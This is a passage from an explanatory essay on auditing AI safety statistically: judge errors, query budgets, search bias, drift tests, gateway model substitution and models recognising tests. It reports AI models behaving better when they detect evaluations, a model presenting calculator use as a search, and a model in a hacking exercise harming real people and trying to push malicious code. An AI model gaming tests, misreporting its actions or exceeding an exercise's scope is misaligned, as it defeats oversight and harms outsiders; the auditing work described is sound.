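Suppose the pharmacist checks every flagged answer from 5,000 queries and finds no real failures. If the judge catches every failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.060%. If the judge catches only a share *s* of failures, the auditor has to divide that bound by *s*, which raises it to 0.067% when *s* is 90%.

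Judges can be considerably worse than that. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 attempts to get around models' safeguards. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful attempts but missed 23.6% of successful ones overall and 33% of those in biology. If a judge missed a third of failures, the bound after 5,000 queries would be 0.09%.

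In the extreme case, an automated report of zero failures cannot be used to estimate the true failure rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, the automated quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. The underlying judge had described many such problems in its notes, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores.

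Auditors therefore need to measure the catch rate. They can do this by writing dangerous answers, mixing them in with the model's own and counting how many the judge flags. If it catches 45 out of 50, the auditor can combine the uncertainty in both figures into a 95% bound of 0.094% on the failure rate, assuming the written examples are no easier to spot than the model's own failures. Checking answers that the judge passed is less efficient. If the pharmacist reviewed 300 of those and found nothing wrong, up to 1% of them could still be failures, which is ten times the rate the auditor cares about.

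False alarms cause the opposite problem if an auditor skips the manual review. With a judge that has a 1% false-alarm rate, a model that never fails would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300 queries without a flag.

Some answers get no verdict because the call fails, a filter cuts the answer short or the judge cannot read it. *Agentic Security* reports that testing tools often record these as safe, even though successful attacks are probably more likely than unsuccessful ones to end this way. If 50 of the 5,000 answers have no verdict, the auditor cannot rule out that 1% were failures, so the report should count answers without a verdict separately.

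### A plan for 5,000 queries

Suppose the auditor of the medicines assistant has five business days and can send 1,000 queries a day. The auditor divides patients into twelve categories. Infants account for 1% of questions, and the other eleven categories for 9% each. As before, the model gets a fifth of infant doses wrong and makes no other mistakes, but the auditor doesn't know this.

| Stage | Queries | How the auditor chooses them |
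|---|---|---|
| Broad exploration | 600 | 50 random questions from each category |
| Focused search | 600 | Thompson sampling across categories, with new wordings of questions that failed |
| Estimation | 3,000 | 250 fresh random questions from each category, one answer each |
| Reproduction | 600 | Up to 30 findings, each repeated in 20 new conversations |
| Reserve | 200 | Replacements for calls that fail |

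Broad exploration will almost certainly reveal the problem with infant questions, since the chance that all 50 get safe answers is about one in 70,000. A category with a 2% failure rate would have a 36% chance of showing no failures, so the auditor doesn't abandon any category at this point. The focused search then looks for the wordings and ages that cause the worst errors.

Before drawing the estimation questions, the auditor sets their number and the rules for judging them, and can use the search results to do so. An auditor who had found a very severe kind of failure could move some of the 3,000 queries to that category, as long as every category kept a minimum number. In this example, the auditor splits the queries evenly.

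The model gets about 50 of the 250 fresh infant questions wrong. The judge flags about 45 of those answers and about 30 safe ones, so the pharmacist has about 75 to check, which takes about six hours. After correcting for the judge's misses, the auditor estimates that the model gets 20% of infant doses wrong, give or take five percentage points. Infant questions make up 1% of all questions, so these errors add 0.2 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

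Ignoring judge errors, the upper bound on the overall rate is about 0.39%. A random sample of 3,000 questions would typically give the same bound, but only about 30 would concern infants, too few to estimate well how often the model gets infant doses wrong.

In the reproduction stage, the auditor asks the question behind each finding again several times and has a different judge mark the new answers. If a question produces a dangerous answer 20% of the time, 20 repeats have a 99% chance of producing at least one more. If the rate is only 5%, the chance falls to 64%. A finding that doesn't recur may therefore still be real, and the auditor should report it as unconfirmed.

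The search and the reproduction leave fewer queries for estimation. If the auditor had used all 5,000 queries for estimation, the upper bound for a category without failures would be 0.7% instead of 1.2%. But the search and the reproduction give the developer up to 30 tested examples to work from.

### Why search results stay out of the estimate

If the auditor added the failures from the search to those from the estimation stage, the resulting rate would mostly reflect where the auditor chose to look, as with the audit that asked only about infants.

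Weighting each category by its share of use would correct for the extra infant questions, but not for choosing a wording because it happened to fail often. Suppose the auditor tries 100 wordings of a question ten times each, and every wording has a true failure rate of 5%. There is a 69% chance that at least one wording will fail three or more times, so an auditor who reports only the wording that failed most often will probably give a failure rate of 30% or more, even though that wording is no worse than the others. Testing it again with fresh queries would give about 5% on average.

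Judge errors add to the bias. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that when an attack generates many answers and keeps those a judge scores as harmful, it also keeps harmless answers that the judge mislabeled.

Active testing can use adaptively chosen queries because the auditor records the selection probabilities, and e-processes can because the auditor places each bet before seeing the answer. An ordinary search does neither, so its results can show that a failure exists but not how common it is. To estimate that, the auditor should draw fresh questions from the same distribution as before the search, including the kinds that the search showed the model answers badly. If the model failed only on questions about infants and the auditor left those out because that failure was already known, the estimated failure rate would be zero.

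Timm and colleagues follow part of this advice in their search for reliable ways around models' safeguards. They started with 1,500 attack prompts and tried each on eight harmful requests in every risk category. If an attack worked on at least half of a category's eight requests, they retested it on 24 new requests from that category. An attack with a true success rate of 25% would pass the first round 11% of the time, but the second only 0.7% of the time. In the last round, they tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the category and required a success rate of at least 75%. Those 72 include the 32 requests already used to select the attacks, so the final success rates may be slightly too high. The other 40 alone would give a fairer estimate.

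## Whether audit results hold for the model that users meet

When an auditor draws fresh questions and finds no failures, the result applies to those kinds of question and to the version of the model that answered them. The public claim is usually broader, for example that an assistant gives safe advice about medicines. That claim can be false if users ask different questions, the company changes the model, or the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

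### When users ask different questions

The medicines assistant gets only infant doses wrong. Its failure rate is 0.2% when questions about infants make up 1% of the total. If a parenting magazine recommends the assistant and that share rises to 10%, the failure rate rises to 2%, even though the model has not changed. An auditor who had found no failures in 300 random questions before the recommendation would have correctly reported an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, but that bound would no longer hold.

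Kaur shows that a model that almost never fails in the test can still fail on nearly every request in use. This would happen if it failed on just one kind of request, which was rare in the test but made up nearly everything users ask. A zero-failure result therefore puts no bound on the failure rate in use unless the auditor assumes some link between the test and real use, as in step-by-step certification.

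An auditor can assume that no kind of request is more than *c* times as common among users as in the test. The failure rate among users is then at most *c* times the rate in the test. With *c* = 10, 300 safe answers support a bound of 10% instead of 1%, and a bound of 1% requires about 3,000. If the test leaves out a kind of request that users make, no value of *c* is large enough.

An auditor who tests each category separately doesn't have to guess *c*. In the earlier audit of twelve categories with 250 queries each, an auditor who found no failures could say with 95% confidence that all twelve failure rates were below 2.2%. The overall rate would then be below 2.2% for any mix of those categories, as long as the questions within each one resemble what users ask.

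### Two benchmarks and 9,089 real queries

Kaur also measured how far two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from ordinary use by comparing their prompts with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 on a measure that counted shared words and 0.19 on one that compared meanings. Their similarity to the real queries was less than a third of that, at 0.057 and 0.055.

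Some of this gap is unsurprising, because real conversations cover topics as different as recipes and homework, and a collection that varied will have a low similarity to almost anything. Kaur also found that the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so passing both does not show that a model is safe on the requests that fall between them.

Kaur points out that because the conversations come from ordinary users, the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmark represents misuse. An adversarial benchmark may be far from ordinary use but close to what attackers send. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. The results are still a good reason not to treat a clean AdvBench score as a failure rate for ordinary users.

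### Replaying real conversations

A company can bring its tests much closer to real use by replaying past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a procedure in which the company takes recent conversations with an old model, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. The company then counts the failures to forecast the failure rate after release.

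*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. In 13 comparable cases, a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, and the replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right.

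The forecasts did less well against a simple baseline that assumes nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the replays gave the better forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and they were no better on average by the measure Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the replay and the real system, such as how answers were generated or how the tools behaved. Engineers can probably reduce these differences.

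Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's recent conversations, but they can use public ones. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. That is a good result for an outsider, but 100,000 queries would take 100 days at 1,000 a day. An auditor who replayed only 5,000 would have a 61% chance of seeing no cases of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers. Even OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000.

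### Testing whether the model has changed

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

An auditor can check for changes without repeating the whole audit. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare the current model's answers with the original's on the same prompts. A judge gives every answer a score between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network, trained only on earlier scores, then assigns each score a number φ between −½ and ½. The auditor starts with $1, as in the betting tests described earlier, and after each prompt multiplies it by

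[1 + φ(original's score) − φ(current model's score)] / e<sup>ε</sup>

Suppose the network has learned to assign 0.2 to safe answers and −0.2 to dangerous ones. The numerator is 1.4 if the original model gave a safe answer and the current model gives a dangerous one, 0.6 if the reverse is true, and 1 if the models agree. The tolerance, ε, is the amount of change the auditor will ignore. With ε = 0.01, the auditor loses about 1% of the money on every prompt where the models agree, so the money can grow only if the difference between the models is larger than the tolerance. If the money reaches $20, the auditor concludes that the change exceeds the tolerance, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

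Richter and colleagues tried this with no tolerance on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They undid each model's safety training to produce ten altered versions. For Llama 3, the test detected the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and more heavily altered versions sooner. When they compared each original with itself, fewer than 5% of tests raised a false alarm within 4,000 prompts.

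They then trained Llama 3 on five sets of harmless tasks and set the tolerance to the difference a change in sampling settings would make. All five versions had become more toxic, and the test detected every one in all 24 runs of 4,000 prompts. The most toxic of the five, trained on tasks such as describing computer code and detecting stereotypes, was worse than a version that someone had deliberately trained to refuse less. This is a good reason to check a model even after updates that seem unrelated to safety.

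These changes affected toxicity scores across many prompts. Changes in rare failures take more prompts to detect. If the rate of dangerous answers rose from 0.2% to 1%, the test would need about 1,000 prompts even with the best possible bets and no tolerance. Richter and colleagues also say the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which make the model misbehave only after a particular trigger.

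The auditor has to plan for this test during the first audit by saving the model's answers, because an outsider can no longer query the original version once the company has replaced it.

### Splitting a year's queries

Suppose the developer fixes the mistakes with infants, and the auditor can ask 6,000 random dose questions a year. At some point after the January audit, an update raises the failure rate to 1%. If each check has probability *d* of revealing a failure, the average wait from the update to the first revealed failure is (1/*d* − ½) times the interval between checks. We subtract ½ because the update comes, on average, halfway through an interval.

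| Plan | Upper bound after no failures in January | Chance that one check reveals a failure | Average wait for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 in January | 0.05% | No checks | 6 months |
| 3,000 in January, 250 a month | 0.10% | 92% | 18 days |
| 3,000 in January, 57 a week | 0.10% | 44% | 13 days |
| 3,000 in January, 100 a month, 1,800 in reserve | 0.10% | 63% | 33 days |

Using all 3,000 queries in January only halves the bound, which stops applying at the first update. Regular checks are much more useful. But making them ever smaller and more frequent adds little, since sending the queries one at a time throughout the year would still mean an average wait of 12 days.

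The last plan is probably the best of the four, because an auditor who sees a failure needs queries to follow it up. One failure does not prove that the model has changed, since the January result was consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.1%. The auditor could run 300 fresh queries from the reserve after each failure and conclude that the model has got worse if at least two of them fail. If the failure rate has risen to 1%, a follow-up will detect the change 80% of the time. If the rate has stayed at 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm over the whole year is about 4%. After one follow-up, 1,500 queries remain in the reserve for an audit of the new version, enough for a bound of 0.2% on its failure rate.

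Random checks of this size can easily miss the return of an old fault. If an update brought back the infant mistakes, the overall rate would be 0.2%, and 100 random questions would reveal it only 18% of the time. Twenty extra questions about infants would reveal it 99% of the time. Every check should therefore include some questions that the model used to get wrong.

### When a different model answers

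Many users reach a model through a reseller or "gateway", which passes on their requests and could secretly use a cheaper model for some of them. An auditor who tests the developer's own API learns nothing about such substitutions. Several methods from 2026 are meant to detect them from the answers.

*KBF* (2026) asks harmless-looking questions at the edge of what a model knows and compares the answers with those from the official API. Across 16 commercial endpoints (the addresses where programs send requests), it caught all 155 substitutions that would save a reseller money. It also raised no false alarms when comparing a model with itself, but with only 16 such comparisons, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% by the zero-failure formula.

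Substitution is harder to detect when a gateway diverts only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write, after allowing for legitimate differences in settings. It needed a few hundred queries, a few cents and a few minutes of computing to detect that 10% of requests were being diverted. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) runs a small pilot to predict how many queries the audit will need, then reuses the pilot's answers to identify the substitute and estimate its share of requests.

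A dishonest gateway can also switch models in the middle of a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) warns that a gateway could hide the switch by making it late and leaving the first model's text in the history, because the second model can then appear to be the first. Auditors would miss the switch if they tested only the opening answer, and might miss it even if they looked for the second model's usual style.

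These methods reveal that a different model is answering, but they do not show whether it is more dangerous. An auditor can measure the danger by sending a random sample of queries through the gateway that users go through, provided that the gateway treats the auditor like any other customer. The sample then includes the substitute's answers in the same proportion as users receive them.

### Models that recognise tests

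UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Earlier, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the rate for Chinese models rose from almost zero to nearly that of American models within a few months.

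A model can consider that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96% does not measure how much the results were distorted. Anthropic's own figures come closer to measuring this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company's tools linked an internal recognition of the test to a specific choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much.

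Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In one task that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the tester added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) calls these results very tentative because they took only a couple of days' work.

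### Why more queries of the same kind don't help

Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test and fails 1% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 96% of the auditor's queries, the failure rate in the audit is 0.04%, and there is an 89% chance that 300 queries will produce no failures. The auditor would need about 7,500 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, compared with 299 if the model recognised none of them. If the model recognises every query, the audit will find no failures regardless of how many queries the auditor sends.

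More queries tighten the upper bound on the failure rate in the audit, but the auditor needs a bound on the rate for requests that don't look like tests. After 3,000 safe answers, the audit bound is 0.1%, but the rate on those requests could be 25 times as high, or 2.5%. The auditor could correct for this by dividing the bound by the share of queries the model didn't recognise as tests, but doesn't know that share because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

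Kaur makes a related argument that a model's answers in an audit may not be independent. If the model settles on one way of behaving as soon as it infers that it is being tested, all its answers follow from that choice, and three hundred of them could provide little more evidence about the model than a single trial.

Recognizing a test does not always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for models that often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose did, and a false purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from the true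 one. This fits the Fable 5.2 result, because the line in that experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

### Making tests look like real use

The best-supported way to make tests harder for a model to recognise is to replay real conversations. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and almost 100% of traditional tests such as coding benchmarks.

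Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and websites that keep changing. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools, with access to the original files and records of earlier tool calls. When real and imitated runs were compared, this raised the share of imitations that passed as real from 11.6% to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. Outside auditors would rarely have those files and records.

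Auditors who write their own questions can at least check how artificial the questions seem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested in its safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except on attempts to get around its safeguards, where the model sometimes pointed out what the user was trying to do. A high rate is a useful warning, but the report acknowledges that a low rate does not prove the model is unaware of being tested.

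An outside auditor can also measure the effect directly by running the same task with and without a line that states the purpose of the test. If the difference is as large as Fable 5.2's, about 25 runs of each version would detect it 80% of the time. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the line would give no new information to a model that had already recognised the test.

### Testing without notice

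To keep the company or a gateway from preparing special treatment, an auditor can test from ordinary accounts, on dates the company does not know, and spread the queries over days so that they don't stand out. *KBF* uses questions that look harmless and are easy to replace for a similar reason, since a gateway that recognised them could send only those questions to the genuine model.

Secrecy does much less to keep the model itself from recognizing a test, because that recognition depends on the text of the prompt. An invented story about a company with suspiciously convenient passwords looks like a test no matter who sends it. Unannounced testing and realistic questions therefore solve different problems, and an auditor should use both if the budget allows.

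### What incidents add

In July 2026, the UK institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it tried to get malicious code into software that outsiders used.

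Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models. They advise counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. This is sensible because a model that wrongly decides its targets are simulated can do the same harm outside a test.

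Newer models behaved better in the same kind of exercise, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from training or from the models recognising the test. Running that exercise more times would not settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict good behaviour in it.

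Records of real use could show whether an audit's forecast was right, but incident reports alone rarely give a failure rate. They include only the failures that someone noticed and disclosed, and usually omit how many times the model did the same kind of work safely. OpenAI discovered its 21-fold error about calculator hacking because it could count cases in its own traffic after release. An outside auditor can check a forecast this way only if the company publishes those counts or lets the auditor make them.
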